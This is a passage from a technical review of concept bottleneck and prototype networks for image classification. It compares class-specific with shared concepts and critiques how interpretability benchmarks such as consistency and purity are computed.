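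Some leakage also occurred with λ = 1, although the model predicted concepts essentially as accurately as one that cannot leak. This is possible because accuracy depends only on whether a score is above or below 0.5. For a picture that contains concept 2 but not concept 1, the model might give concept 1 a score of 0.3 instead of 0. The score still counts as "absent", but the second stage can learn that 0.3 indicates a positive class.

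Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, show how little the concepts may matter. They gave models random strings of letters as concepts, and in another test terms from Roman law, and still reached over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. In these models both stages are linear, so the class scores for features f(x) are

W_f (W_c f(x)) = (W_f W_c) f(x)

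The product of the two matrices is a single matrix, so the model can act as an ordinary linear classifier whose predictions don't depend on what its concepts mean. Tapli and colleagues address this by adding a non-linear step to the first stage.

Srivastava and colleagues proved a related result for a first stage with random weights. Suppose a linear classifier with weights w works on d features, and a second one has access only to k random combinations of those features. The expected squared error of the best imitation is then at most

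v (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

for k below d, and zero for k of at least d, where v is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features, 256 random "concepts" halve the bound and 512 eliminate the error.

These results show that class information can pass through a concept layer whatever the concepts are called, but not that individual concepts become class-specific, because the information may be spread over hundreds of scores. In the example by Parisini and colleagues, however, a single concept became close to a class detector.

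Neural collapse and leakage are both properties of the trained network, and a faithful explanation should reveal them. But leakage depends heavily on how the designers set up training. Parisini and colleagues point out that leakage cannot occur if the two stages learn separately and the second receives only yes-or-no values. They also found that an incomplete list of concepts causes leakage. If the listed concepts are not enough to identify the class, training rewards the model for storing the missing information in the scores for those concepts.

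### Reasons to prefer class-specific concepts

Class-specific concepts have practical advantages, and the simplest is that they keep explanations short. Chen and colleagues compare ProtoPNet's output to a "scoring sheet" for each class. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the sheet lists a similarity of 6.499 to the species' typical head, 4.392 to its typical wing, and so on for at most ten prototypes. The last stage of training pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero, so the sheet accounts for most of the class's score. A user interested in one ImageNet class can also run ACE on 50 pictures of it without processing the other 999 classes.

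A concept that counts towards only one class also has one clear role, and a user can judge whether that role makes sense. For example, ACE found jerseys as a concept for basketball, so a user can ask whether the network would recognise the sport without them.

Similar classes may need concepts of their own because the differences between them are small. One of ProtoPNet's prototypes represents the yellow stripes on the wing of the golden-winged warbler, and the image patches closest to it all come from that species. A general wing concept would not identify the bird. Zhao and colleagues argue that a single pool of concepts for all classes makes unrelated classes share concepts and weakens the model's ability to tell them apart. They are equally critical of giving each class a fully separate list, and propose merging only some of the concepts.

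Descriptions written for each class may also help when there are few training images. With one image per class, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 51.7% for a linear classifier on CLIP's features. The advantage disappeared by four images per class. Yang and colleagues did not compare LaBo with a shared list in this test, so the gain may come from the language model's knowledge and not from giving each class its own descriptions.

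There is weaker evidence that separate concepts help people understand fine distinctions. Fel and colleagues asked participants to study a network's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predict its output for new pictures. For huskies and wolves, participants given CRAFT's explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as those given none. For kit foxes and red foxes, which are much harder to tell apart, the ratio was 0.87, so the explanations appear to have made participants slightly less accurate. None of the heat-map methods improved accuracy in the fox test either, so class-specific concepts alone can't explain the result. But two separate lists, one for each fox, don't show which concepts the foxes share, and a participant would have to work that out before finding the difference.

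## How concepts are shared across classes, and what is gained and lost

ProtoPNet learns one eye prototype for the Henslow's sparrow and another for the Lincoln's sparrow. *ProtoPShare* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2020) uses this pair to introduce a network in which both species share a single prototype. Later methods share concepts by learning which classes should use them, by forming them before the network receives any class labels, or by extracting them from all classes at once.

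### Merging prototypes after training

ProtoPShare starts from a fully trained ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class and merges those that behave alike. It can't rely on the distance between two prototype vectors, because ProtoPNet's separation cost pushes prototypes of different classes apart even when they show the same part. Instead, it compares how prototypes p and q respond to the training images:

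similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σ_x (g(x, p) − g(x, q))²

Here g(x, p) is the score of the best match for p anywhere in image x. As an invented example, suppose p scores 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5 on three images, and q scores 2.8, 1.1 and 0.4. The squared differences add up to 0.06, so the similarity is 1/0.06, or about 16.7. If q scored 0.5, 3.0 and 1.0 instead, the similarity would be about 0.1.

In each round, ProtoPShare merges a fixed percentage of the most similar pairs of prototypes. It deletes one prototype in each pair, p, and adds p's last-layer weights to those of the other, q, so the class that used p now uses q. It then briefly retrains the last layer. In one case it merged 18 prototypes from 17 species into a single prototype for a belly brighter than the wings. The merged prototypes also show which classes the network treats as similar. On Stanford Cars, a dataset of photographs of 196 car models,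 the Audi S5 coupe shares four prototypes with the convertible version and none with an Acura sedan.

With a ResNet34 network and 400 prototypes left after merging, ProtoPShare classified 74.7% of the CUB test birds correctly. A ProtoPNet trained with only 400 prototypes reached 72.6%, and a network whose classes all shared 400 prototypes from the start reached 68.3%. With DenseNet121 and 1,000 prototypes, the three accuracies were 74.7%, 46.2% and 37.6%, in the same order. So training a large class-specific set and then merging it worked better than training a small set from the start. But with ResNet34, a ProtoPNet with 1,655 prototypes reaches 79.5%, about five percentage points more than ProtoPShare with 400.

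These accuracies are weak evidence that the merged prototypes show the same part, because the network still worked surprisingly well when Rymarczyk and colleagues merged random pairs until half of its prototypes were gone. The retrained last layer may have compensated for the merging.

They also prove that merging can't change a prediction if the winning class c leads every rival k by at least

(n_c + n_k) log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

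where n_c and n_k are the numbers of prototypes that the two classes have lost and δ lies between 0 and 1. The logarithm is always above log 2, or 0.69. If two competing species have each lost eight of their ten prototypes, the winner's lead must therefore exceed about 11 (calculated here). The proof also assumes that merged prototypes lie close together in feature space, whereas the similarity measure is meant to find matching prototypes that lie far apart. The guarantee may not cover the merges for which the method was designed.

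### A common pool with slots for each class

The same group's next model, ProtoPool, learns during training which classes should use which prototypes. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, give the 200 bird species a common pool of 202 prototypes and give each species up to ten slots. A slot is a list of probabilities q_i, one for each prototype in the pool, and its score for an image is

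slot score = Σ_i q_i g_i

where g_i is prototype i's similarity to the image. At first every prototype has a probability of about 0.005, so the slot averages over the whole pool. By the end of training, one probability is close to 1 and the slot stands for that prototype alone. Slots of several species can settle on the same prototype.

A network can't learn this choice by simply picking the largest value, because gradient-based training needs small changes in the preferences to produce small changes in the error. ProtoPool therefore uses the *Gumbel-Softmax* function, which approximates a choice smoothly:

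q_i = exp((a_i + η_i)/τ) / Σ_m exp((a_m + η_m)/τ)

The a_i are learned preferences, the η_i are random noise, and τ is a "temperature" that controls how concentrated the probabilities are. Without noise, three prototypes with preferences 1.0, 0.5 and 0 have probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the first prototype has a probability of 0.993 (calculated here). The noise varies which prototypes a slot selects early in training, then shrinks so that the choice can settle.

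So far, all ten slots of a species could end up with the same prototype. To discourage this, ProtoPool adds a penalty equal to the sum of the cosine similarities between the slots' probability lists, which is zero only if no prototype appears in two slots of the same species. It also scores each prototype by its highest similarity in the image minus its average similarity over the image, so a prototype that matches the whole background about equally well scores close to zero. In one example, a prototype for striped wings had a highest similarity of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, so it scored 5.58.

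ProtoPool illustrates each prototype with the closest patch from any class assigned to it. The prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler share four prototypes for yellow feathers and have separate ones for heads and wing feathers. The pool therefore contains both shared and class-specific prototypes, as defined by the classes they are assigned to.

ProtoPool's clearest advantage is that it uses few prototypes. With ResNet34, it reached 80.3% accuracy on CUB using 202 prototypes, slightly above ProtoPNet's 79.5% using 1,655. On Stanford Cars, it reached 89.3% with 195 prototypes, compared with 86.1% for a ProtoPNet with 1,960. TesNet, a class-specific network with about ten times as many prototypes as ProtoPool, scored higher than both, at 82.7% on CUB and 92.6% on Stanford Cars.

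### Channels learned before the class labels

PIP-Net, introduced by Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, has no stored prototype vectors. Each channel of the network's feature grid serves as a prototype. At every position in the grid, a softmax function turns the channel values into positive numbers that add up to 1, so the channels compete and each patch belongs mostly to one of them. A prototype's score s_k is its highest value anywhere in the image. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which applies PIP-Net to chest X-rays, gives the score of class c as

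score_c = Σ_k w_ck s_k,  with every w_ck ≥ 0

Any class can give weight to any channel, and a channel can only add evidence for a class, never subtract it.

PIP-Net first trains its channels without class labels. It makes two altered versions of a picture, for example with different colours, and rewards the network for assigning the same patch to the same channel in both. The network could do this by assigning every patch of every picture to one channel, so a second term requires each channel to be present somewhere in every batch of training images. PIP-Net then adds the classification error and trains the whole network again.

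This second stage can still make a channel more specific to one class, which may be why PIP-Net had lower class-independence than QPM on CUB. Training without labels also doesn't ensure that people can recognise the learned concepts. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, reports that its users often come across prototypes without a clear meaning.

ProtoPNet fixes a number of prototypes for each class and cannot share them, so the total must grow with the number of classes. Some later work attributes this limit to prototype networks in general, but it doesn't apply to ProtoPool, which learns which prototypes from a common pool to assign to each class, or to PIP-Net, which has no assignment at all. The narrower claim that sharing needs a suitable mechanism is more defensible, because the network that simply connected every class to every prototype did badly in the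 ProtoPShare experiments. ProtoPool's original tests covered at most 200 classes, so they don't show how many prototypes a dataset such as ImageNet would need.

### Three prototype networks on four datasets

Schlinge and colleagues trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net under the same conditions, with a ResNet-50 network and a grid of 7 by 7 cells. They used four datasets, which were CUB, Stanford Cars, the ten animal classes of NICO, and AWA2. They split the NICO classes so that training and test pictures had different backgrounds. On AWA2, which has 50 kinds of animal, the networks had to predict 49 visible attributes. This is a multi-label task, because several attributes apply to each picture. The table gives the average accuracy over four runs, with the number of prototypes in brackets.

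| Dataset | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 70.2% (2,000) | 67.3% (205) | 74.0% (858) |
| Stanford Cars | 82.6% (1,960) | 83.3% (201) | 85.8% (514) |
| NICO | 90.0% (50) | 89.9% (50) | 91.4% (at most 2,048) |
| AWA2 | 43.9% (490) | 46.3% (168) | 62.4% (206) |

ProtoPool did worst on the birds. Schlinge and colleagues suggest that simple colours and shapes are enough to describe a tyre shared by many cars, while the features that bird species share are more complex. In its original tests, however, ProtoPool beat ProtoPNet on birds, and its accuracy with ResNet34 was 13 points higher than in this comparison. Schlinge and colleagues attribute their lower scores to shorter prototype vectors and the way they corrected for unequal class sizes. ProtoPool's low rank on birds may therefore depend on the training set-up.

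They also conclude that shared prototypes may suit multi-label tasks better, but accuracy alone doesn't support this. ProtoPool beat ProtoPNet by 2.5 points on AWA2, and its results had a standard deviation of 6.5 points across runs. The better evidence is that ProtoPool's last layer was much simpler, with 96% of its weights close to zero, compared with 18% for ProtoPNet.

NICO offers the fairest comparison of ProtoPNet's class-specific prototypes and ProtoPool's shared ones, because each model had 50 prototypes. Their accuracies were almost identical, but ProtoPool's explanations were shorter because about 3 of its prototypes were noticeably active in a picture on average, compared with about 16 for ProtoPNet. On birds, however, about 168 of ProtoPool's 205 prototypes were active in a typical picture, which makes it hard to tell what any one of them adds.

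ProtoPool's prototypes also covered more background than those of the other two networks on CUB, and ProtoPNet's covered the least. Schlinge and colleagues find this intuitive, since many species appear in front of the same leaves or water, and a shared prototype can easily represent such backgrounds. But sharing can't be the whole explanation, because in example pictures from NICO and AWA2, ProtoPool focused more on the animals, while PIP-Net, which also shares its prototypes, focused more on the background. Background prototypes may still help classification. When the researchers applied ProtoPNet's pruning step, which is meant to remove such prototypes, accuracy on birds fell by about one point.

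The three networks differ in much more than sharing. ProtoPool has about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet on the two fine-grained datasets and measures similarity differently, but it keeps ProtoPNet's cluster and separation loss terms. PIP-Net uses channels instead of stored vectors, forbids negative weights and learns from pairs of altered images. Schlinge and colleagues know of no class-specific network that uses channels as prototypes, so nobody can yet tell how much of PIP-Net's lead comes from its channels rather than from sharing. Their ProtoPNet started with weights of 0 between a prototype and other classes, instead of the original −0.5, which removes part of the pressure towards class-specific prototypes.

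### One autoencoder for all classes

FaCT trains one sparse autoencoder on a network's features from all classes. The network must be of a special kind, called B-cos, whose layers have no constant terms. A unit with a weight vector w of length 1 computes

output = (w · x) |cos(w, x)|^(B−1)

where x is the input and B is a fixed number. For B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the product w · x is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8. The same result comes from multiplying x by the weights (0.6, 0). For any given picture, each layer therefore amounts to a plain multiplication by a matrix, and so does a whole stack of layers.

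Because the later layers receive only the autoencoder's reconstruction, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues can write each class score in terms of the concept activations u alone:

score_c = Σ_k Σ_(positions i) w̃_cik u_ik = Σ_k contribution_ck

For this picture, w̃_cik is the effective weight between concept k at position i and class c. The contributions add up exactly to the score because neither the autoencoder nor the layers after it add a constant that belongs to no concept. All classes use the same activations, but each has its own effective weights, so a single wheel concept can contribute different amounts to "school bus" and to another vehicle class.

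The sum is exact for the unmodified picture, but the effective weights depend on the picture. Removing a concept changes the weights of the others, so its contribution may not equal the drop in the score. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested how closely the two agree by deleting concepts in order of importance in 400 ImageNet pictures. The score fell faster when they ranked concepts by contribution than by a gradient-based measure or CRAFT's Sobol indices. The Sobol indices were at a disadvantage because the large number of concepts forced the researchers to use 4 rounds of random sampling instead of CRAFT's 32. Even with 4 rounds, each picture needed more than 32,000 passes through the network.

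FaCT's ImageNet accuracy was less than three percentage points below that of the original B-cos networks in every layer and architecture tested. It also needed little extra computation. A DenseNet took at most 112 seconds to process 50,000 pictures with the autoencoder, compared with 104 seconds without it.

### A basketball picture read as volleyball

In the basketball picture that FaCT labelled "volleyball", the concepts that supported both sports included balls, jerseys, limbs and a man in a sports shirt. The pictures that activated the jersey concept most strongly came from both sports. An ordinary heat map of the two scores did not make the cause of the confusion clear.

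A shared set also makes it possible to split the *difference* between two scores, since each concept has a contribution to both:

score_volleyball − score_basketball = Σ_k (contribution_k,volleyball − contribution_k,basketball)

The next table works through this with invented numbers.

| Concept | Volleyball | Basketball | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerseys | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ball | 4 | 3 | +1 |
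| "Volleyball" | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| "Basketball" | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | +2 |

In this example, the jerseys help explain why both scores are high, but the mistake comes mostly from the concept named "volleyball" and not at all from the jerseys. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues give each contribution as a percentage of all the positive contributions to the same score, rather than as a raw amount. On that scale, the jerseys would supply 42% of the volleyball score and 50% of the basketball score, although they add the same amount to both. The percentages show which concepts matter for each prediction, but explaining why one class scored higher requires the raw contributions.

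CRAFT can't make this comparison directly. For the same picture, it finds two unconnected floor concepts in a ResNet-50, one for each class. Each concept's Sobol index is a share of the variation in its own class's score. Because the two indices describe different scores, subtracting one from the other wouldn't show whether the floor favoured volleyball.

The case illustrates well what a shared set allows, but it is a single picture and the concept names are uncertain. An automatic tool suggested words for each concept, and the researchers chose the best of its top three. Even then, the man in a sports shirt was labelled "rugby" and the limbs were labelled "flexible". A user would have to look at the example images to understand either concept.

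### Sharing only some of the concepts

PS-CBM, the partially shared concept bottleneck model from Zhao and colleagues, merges concepts only if they behave almost identically. First, the language model GPT-4o writes a separate list of concepts for each class, using a text prompt and a few varied pictures of the class. CLIP then measures the similarity A_ij between each training image i and each concept j, and PS-CBM drops concepts that match their class's pictures poorly.

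The merging step compares two concepts by the cosine similarity of their columns in A, which shows whether they match the same images to the same degree. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For every remaining concept, find all the others whose similarity to it exceeds a threshold.
2. Keep the concept with the most such neighbours and delete the neighbours.
3. Give the kept concept all the classes that belonged to it or to a deleted neighbour.
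4. Repeat until every concept has been kept or deleted.

Finally, PS-CBM limits the number of concepts that belong to only one class to K per class.

The threshold is very high, between 0.9996 and 0.9999, because of how CLIP's values are distributed. Suppose the similarities for every concept average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Even two unrelated concepts would then have a cosine of 0.990, because the entries are all positive and nearly equal. A cosine of 0.9996 would correspond to an ordinary correlation of about 0.96 (calculated here from these assumed values).

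On CIFAR-10, the merged set links "headlights" to cars and trucks and "hooves" to deer and horses, while "a beak" remains specific to birds. PS-CBM labels a training image as containing a concept only if the image's class is linked to that concept and the CLIP similarity between the image and the concept is high enough. Merging therefore reduces the problem described earlier for VLG-CBM, where ravens count as having no black wings if "black wings" is missing from the raven class's list. The problem remains for classes that should be linked to the merged concept but aren't.

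Zhao and colleagues compared PS-CBM with other concept bottleneck models on 11 datasets, using features from the same CLIP network. Several of the other models share a single pool of concepts across classes. DN-CBM gets its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, LF-CBM from a language model and DCBM from image segments, while Res-CBM adds concepts step by step. V2C-CBM, LaBo and VLG-CBM have separate concepts for each class. PS-CBM had the highest accuracy on every dataset, including 70.1% on CUB and 74.0% on ImageNet. Some of the published averages don't match the published results for individual datasets, so the accuracies in this table were recalculated from those individual results.

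| Model | Concept set | Average accuracy | Average number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS-CBM | Partially shared | 78.4% | 545 |
| DN-CBM | Shared | 76.3% | 8,192 |
| VLG-CBM | Class-specific | 75.8% | 732 |
| LaBo | Class-specific | 75.1% | 7,900 |
| V2C-CBM | Class-specific | 74.1% | 7,500 |
| LF-CBM | Shared | 72.2% | 718 |
| Res-CBM | Shared | 71.8% | 291 |
| DCBM | Shared | 70.6% | 2,048 |

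The fully shared models rank second and last among the eight, so sharing alone doesn't determine accuracy. PS-CBM's lead could also come from its other design choices, such as concepts written with access to example pictures. An ordinary linear classifier on the same features averaged 76.3%, about two points less than PS-CBM. The concept labels may account for part of this gap, because PS-CBM computes them with a different CLIP network from the one that supplies the features.

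Two further experiments test the sharing more directly. In one, Zhao and colleagues built fully separate, partially shared and fully shared versions of their own model, and the partially shared version was the most accurate. In the other, they varied K, the number of class-specific concepts allowed per class. Accuracy rose sharply when K went from zero to one and levelled off after two, which suggests that a class needs one or two concepts of its own in addition to the shared ones. However, each increase in K also enlarges the whole set, by up to 200 concepts on CUB, so some of the gain may come from size.

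Accuracy also depends on a setting unrelated to sharing. When Zhao and colleagues lowered the CLIP threshold for filtering and labelling from 0.20 to 0.15, average accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.1%, although the number of concepts hardly changed. That drop is about as large as PS-CBM's lead over DN-CBM. The experiments therefore support partial sharing within PS-CBM, but they are weaker evidence that partial sharing explains its lead over other models.

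### Searching a large shared set

A shared set doesn't have to contain more concepts in total than class-specific sets do. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues ran CRAFT with 16 concepts for each ImageNet class, or 16,000 in total, while FaCT had 16,384 in the last block of the same type of network. To understand one class, a CRAFT user has 16 concepts to inspect, but any of FaCT's 16,384 might matter. In a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 16 active units per cell, up to 784 different concepts can be active in one picture (calculated here). Far fewer account for 80% of the positive contributions to a score, so a user can begin with the largest contributions.

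This works well only if a few concepts dominate. Zhao and colleagues show a bird picture for which DN-CBM's five largest contributions came from concepts named "sparrow", "Debian", "Turkmenistan", "lime" and "owl". Together these contributed 0.91, and all the other concepts 1.54. LaBo's explanations were even more scattered. In one case, the five largest contributions added up to about 0.06 and the rest to 3.84. LaBo's concepts are class-specific, so sharing alone can't explain the scatter. Both models have thousands of concepts, and neither forces a prediction to depend on a few of them.

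Some shared concepts are too general to be informative. FaCT's earlier layers have a few units that are active in every picture. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these units represent the average feature vector, which the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction. Deleting them sharply reduces accuracy, but they don't help a user understand why the network classified a picture as a bus and not a car. People also gave some of FaCT's concepts low ratings for interpretability, and the researchers leave open whether a model without such concepts could be as accurate.

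But class-specific prototypes can be vague too. Schlinge and colleagues tested three networks, including ProtoPNet, whose prototypes are class-specific, and found that prototypes in all three tended to cover several object parts across the test pictures. PIP-Net's prototypes were slightly more consistent than those of the other two, even though its classes share them.

Reusing concepts across classes can save a user work. Someone who has checked that FaCT's wheel concept responds to wheels doesn't have to repeat the check for every vehicle, whereas CRAFT would require a new check for each class. Reuse also spreads errors, because a wheel concept that also responds to round windows can affect the score of every class that depends on it. The check may also need repeating after retraining. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues scored how well concepts matched between autoencoders trained on the same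 layer with different limits on the number of active units. The score was 0.76 for an earlier block of the DenseNet and 0.70 for the last one, so many concepts reappeared but the sets were not the same.

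## Scores that test a concept only on its own class

Checking the 2,000 prototypes of a bird classifier by eye is impractical, so researchers need automatic scores. In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed two, *consistency* and *stability*, which use the part annotations in CUB. Both test a prototype only on pictures of the species it belongs to. Researchers still use these scores to compare prototype networks, so the choice of pictures matters when they compare class-specific prototypes with shared ones.

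### A box, fifteen parts and a threshold

To compute the consistency score, Huang and colleagues enlarge a prototype's grid of similarities to the size of the picture and centre a 72-by-72-pixel box on the highest value, where the prototype matches the picture best. Any of the 15 bird parts whose annotated position lies inside the box counts as a hit. The box covers about a tenth of a 224-by-224 picture. Because they first crop each picture to the bird, the box can easily contain several parts of the head at once.

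For each part i, they then compute a hit rate over the test pictures x of the prototype's own species:

a_i = Σ_x o_i(x) / Σ_x u_i(x)

Here o_i(x) is 1 if part i is inside the box and 0 otherwise, and u_i(x) is 1 if the part is visible in the picture. A prototype is consistent if its largest hit rate is at least 0.8. A network's consistency score is the percentage of its prototypes that are consistent.

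The visibility term comes from the appendix, where Huang and colleagues explain that some parts are out of sight in some pictures. The term matters because CUB lists the left and right wings as separate parts. Suppose half the birds show only the left wing, the other half show only the right, and a prototype always finds the visible one. The prototype has a hit rate of 1 for both wings with the visibility term, but without it each rate would be 0.5 and the prototype would fail.

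One prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo had a highest hit rate of 0.97, and its box stayed on the head. Another for the same species moved between the wing, belly and feet, and failed.

The stability score is also computed on the test pictures of the prototype's own species. Huang and colleagues add random noise to each picture and check whether the box still contains exactly the same parts. The score is the percentage of pictures in which it does, averaged over all prototypes. A prototype whose box always lies on leaves gets a perfect stability score, because the box contains no parts before or after the noise. In the appendix, Huang and colleagues also require the boxes from before and after the noise to overlap almost completely. With this requirement, ProtoPNet's stability with a ResNet34 network falls from 53.8% to 35.1%.

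Stability compares a picture with a noisy copy of itself, so resemblance between birds of one species doesn't directly raise it. Testing on only one species may still raise the score, because a prototype usually matches its own species more strongly and noise is less likely to move a strong match. Consistency compares different pictures, so testing on one species affects it more directly.

### Thirty pictures or three hundred

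Suppose the left wing is visible in all 30 test pictures of a prototype's species, and the prototype's box contains it in 27 of them. The hit rate is 27/30, or 0.90, so the prototype passes.

Now add nine other species with 30 pictures each. In each of these species, the box contains the wing in only 12 pictures. Over the whole pool of 300 pictures, the hit rate is

(27 + 9 × 12) / 300 = 135 / 300 = 0.45

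and the same prototype fails, although nothing about the network has changed. If all 199 other species in CUB behaved like these nine, the rate would fall to 0.40.

By contrast, a shared prototype that finds the wing in 23 of 30 pictures of every species has a hit rate of 0.77 in either pool, so it fails both times. Across the ten species it finds wings far more reliably than the class-specific prototype does, but the consistency score counts only the class-specific prototype as a success. The threshold makes this worse, because a prototype with 23 hits out of 30 gets the same score as one with none.

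Scores computed on the larger pool can also be unfair. A similarity map always has a highest value, however low, so the box appears even in pictures where the prototype hardly responds. A prototype for a sparrow's head may match a pelican very weakly, and it would be harsh to call the prototype inconsistent because its box landed on the pelican's foot. A fair score over many classes therefore has to account for how strongly the concept responds in each picture.

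### The ranking on birds

The table gives Huang and colleagues' results on CUB with ResNet34. Deformable ProtoPNet, like TesNet, is a later class-specific network. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree that all classes share. The last row shows the network that Huang's group built to improve both scores.

| Network | Prototypes | Images used for each prototype | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
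|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | Shared | The 30 that activate it most | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
| ProtoPNet | Class-specific | Its own class | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| ProtoPool | Shared | The class with the highest assignment score | 32.4% | 57.6% | 80.3% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | Class-specific | Its own class | 39.9% | 57.0% | 81.1% |
| TesNet | Class-specific | Its own class | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
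| Huang's network | Class-specific | Its own class | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

ProtoPool shares prototypes across classes, yet its consistency score is about twice ProtoPNet's. It also scored higher with each of the other four feature extractors tested. A bias toward class-specific concepts therefore doesn't determine every ranking in this benchmark.

The appendix explains part of this result. A shared prototype has no class of its own, so Huang and colleagues had to choose which images to test it on. For ProtoPool, they used images from the class with the highest assignment score for that prototype, so shared prototypes were also tested on only one class. A ProtoPool prototype could mark the wing in one species and the belly in another and still pass, as long as it was consistent in the species they scored. By the end of training, several species may have had a slot assigned to the same prototype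 with a probability close to 1, so tiny differences may decide which species is used for the test.

For ProtoTree, they used the 30 images with the highest activation, because each species has about 30 images. ProtoTree has the lowest consistency in the table. Its images can come from many species, which may have lowered the score, but this is unlikely to be the main reason, because ProtoTree also came last by a wide margin when Nauta's group applied one rule to every network in a test described below.

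Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a chance level, the score that a meaningless prototype would get. If the box landed anywhere in the picture with equal probability, it would contain a given part about 10% of the time, and practically no prototype would reach 0.8. That standard is too easy to beat, because a prototype made of random numbers would still respond to some colours and shapes more than others, and might often land on the same part of similar-looking birds. Without a score for such random prototypes, it is hard to say how much of TesNet's 53.3% reflects what its prototypes learned.

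ProtoPNet scored low, with between 15.1% and 31.6% of its prototypes passing across five feature extractors. Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the prototypes do not represent the same part in different images. Testing each prototype only on images of its own species should have made it easier to pass, which strengthens that conclusion.

They also found that networks with higher consistency tend to be more accurate, and that ProtoPNet is more accurate on species with a larger share of consistent prototypes. They take this as a sign that finding the right part helps classification. However, the difference between species could also be explained by how much the birds within each species vary. If they all look and pose alike, the species is easier to recognise and its prototypes are more likely to land on the same part.

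The score aggregation module described earlier raised consistency from 52.9% to 67.5%. The consistency score uses no pictures of other species, so it is unknown whether the prototypes also found the same part in those species.

Other researchers have adopted the benchmark. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, factorise the features of each class separately, much as CRAFT does, and report more consistent and stable prototypes on CUB than earlier networks. Their method is designed to find patterns that recur within a class, and the benchmark measures that same recurrence. *OPAL* (2026) also measures consistency on test images of the prototype's assigned class.

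### Three premises behind the bias

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues raise the problem of one-class pools for their own measure, which compares image regions by their features, not by annotated parts. Their argument has three premises:

1. Pictures of one class resemble each other more than pictures of different classes do.
2. This resemblance raises a concept's measured consistency, whatever the concept detects.
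3. Only class-specific methods get a one-class pool.

If all three are true, a class-specific set will score higher than an equally good shared set.

Pictures of one class resemble each other on average, with exceptions such as species in which males and females look different.

When a score compares features, the resemblance between images of a class raises it whatever the concept detects. Even a random concept scored about 0.40 within a class, compared with almost zero over all of ImageNet. This isn't strictly true of scores based on part annotations, because a randomly placed box contains the left wing about 10% of the time whether the images show one species or two hundred.

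But real prototypes don't land at random. Suppose a prototype responds to yellow. In its own species, every bird has a yellow throat and no other yellow feathers, so the hit rate for the throat is 1 and the prototype passes as a throat detector. In a second species, only the belly is yellow, and in a third, only the wing. Over equal numbers of pictures from all three species, the hit rate is 0.33 for each part and the prototype fails. Pictures of the first species alone can't distinguish a yellow detector from a throat detector, since yellow and throat always occur together there. For part annotations, the premise therefore holds in a weaker form, because resemblance helps any concept that responds to appearance, which should include most learned concepts.

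In the bird benchmark, ProtoPNet's prototypes were scored on a one-class pool, but ProtoTree's were not. ProtoPool's prototypes also got a one-class pool, so the pool doesn't clearly favour either ProtoPNet or ProtoPool. However, it doesn't test ProtoPool's distinguishing feature, which is that one prototype is supposed to mean the same thing for several species.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues say the earlier score is limited to class-specific concepts and measures the overlap between attribution maps and part annotations. Both descriptions are slightly too simple, since Huang's group also scored two networks with shared prototypes, and their consistency score checks whether annotated points fall inside a box. The criticism of one-class pools doesn't depend on either detail. The bird annotations didn't require such pools, since the part labels are the same for every species.

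### Whether a prototype matters outside its class

One defence of testing a class-specific concept only on images of its own class is that the concept matters only for that class. If a prototype represents the head of a clay-colored sparrow, it may seem irrelevant where its box falls in an image of a pelican.

ProtoPNet, however, compares every picture with every prototype, so a sparrow prototype that responds to a pelican's foot can lower the pelican's score through the negative weights described earlier.

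The final stage of training pushes these negative weights towards zero, which supports the defence, but it doesn't remove them all. Schlinge and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on CUB with 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, which makes 400,000 weights in the last layer. On average, 99.3% were close to zero, leaving about 2,800 that were not. Only 2,000 weights connect a prototype to its own class, so at least 800 of these must connect prototypes to other classes (calculated here from published averages of results that varied considerably between runs). The weights between prototypes and other classes started at zero in this model, so training created these connections.

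They also counted the prototypes that were active in each picture, meaning those whose similarity was more than a tenth of the highest. On average, 1,348 of the 2,000 prototypes were active, and at most ten of these belonged to the species in the picture.

Score aggregation avoids such connections, but the network computes every class's score for every picture, so a Chipping Sparrow prototype that responds to a Field Sparrow's wing can still cause a mistake. A user who asks why the network made that mistake will see the Chipping Sparrow prototypes on a picture of a Field Sparrow. The one-class pool excludes such pictures because it contains only pictures whose true species is Chipping Sparrow.

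Testing a prototype only on its own class is reasonable for finding out what it shows when the network correctly recognises that class, for example the clay-colored sparrow. But it isn't a fair way to rank ProtoPNet against a network whose prototypes are shared by many species.

### Ten best matches or the whole test set

To evaluate PIP-Net, Nauta and colleagues instead took the ten images from any class that were most similar to each prototype, and marked a 32-by-32-pixel patch in each. *Purity* is the share of these patches that contain the centre of the same annotated part. If the beak lies in eight of the ten patches and no other part appears more often, the purity is 0.8. They average this value over all prototypes that the classifier uses, without a threshold. The patch has about a fifth of the area of Huang's box, so a prototype has to locate the part more precisely.

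On the CUB test images, average purity was 0.14 for ProtoTree, 0.36 for ProtoPool, 0.43 for ProtoPShare and 0.46 for ProtoPNet. PIP-Net reached 0.65 with a ResNet and 0.93 with ConvNeXt, a newer type of network.

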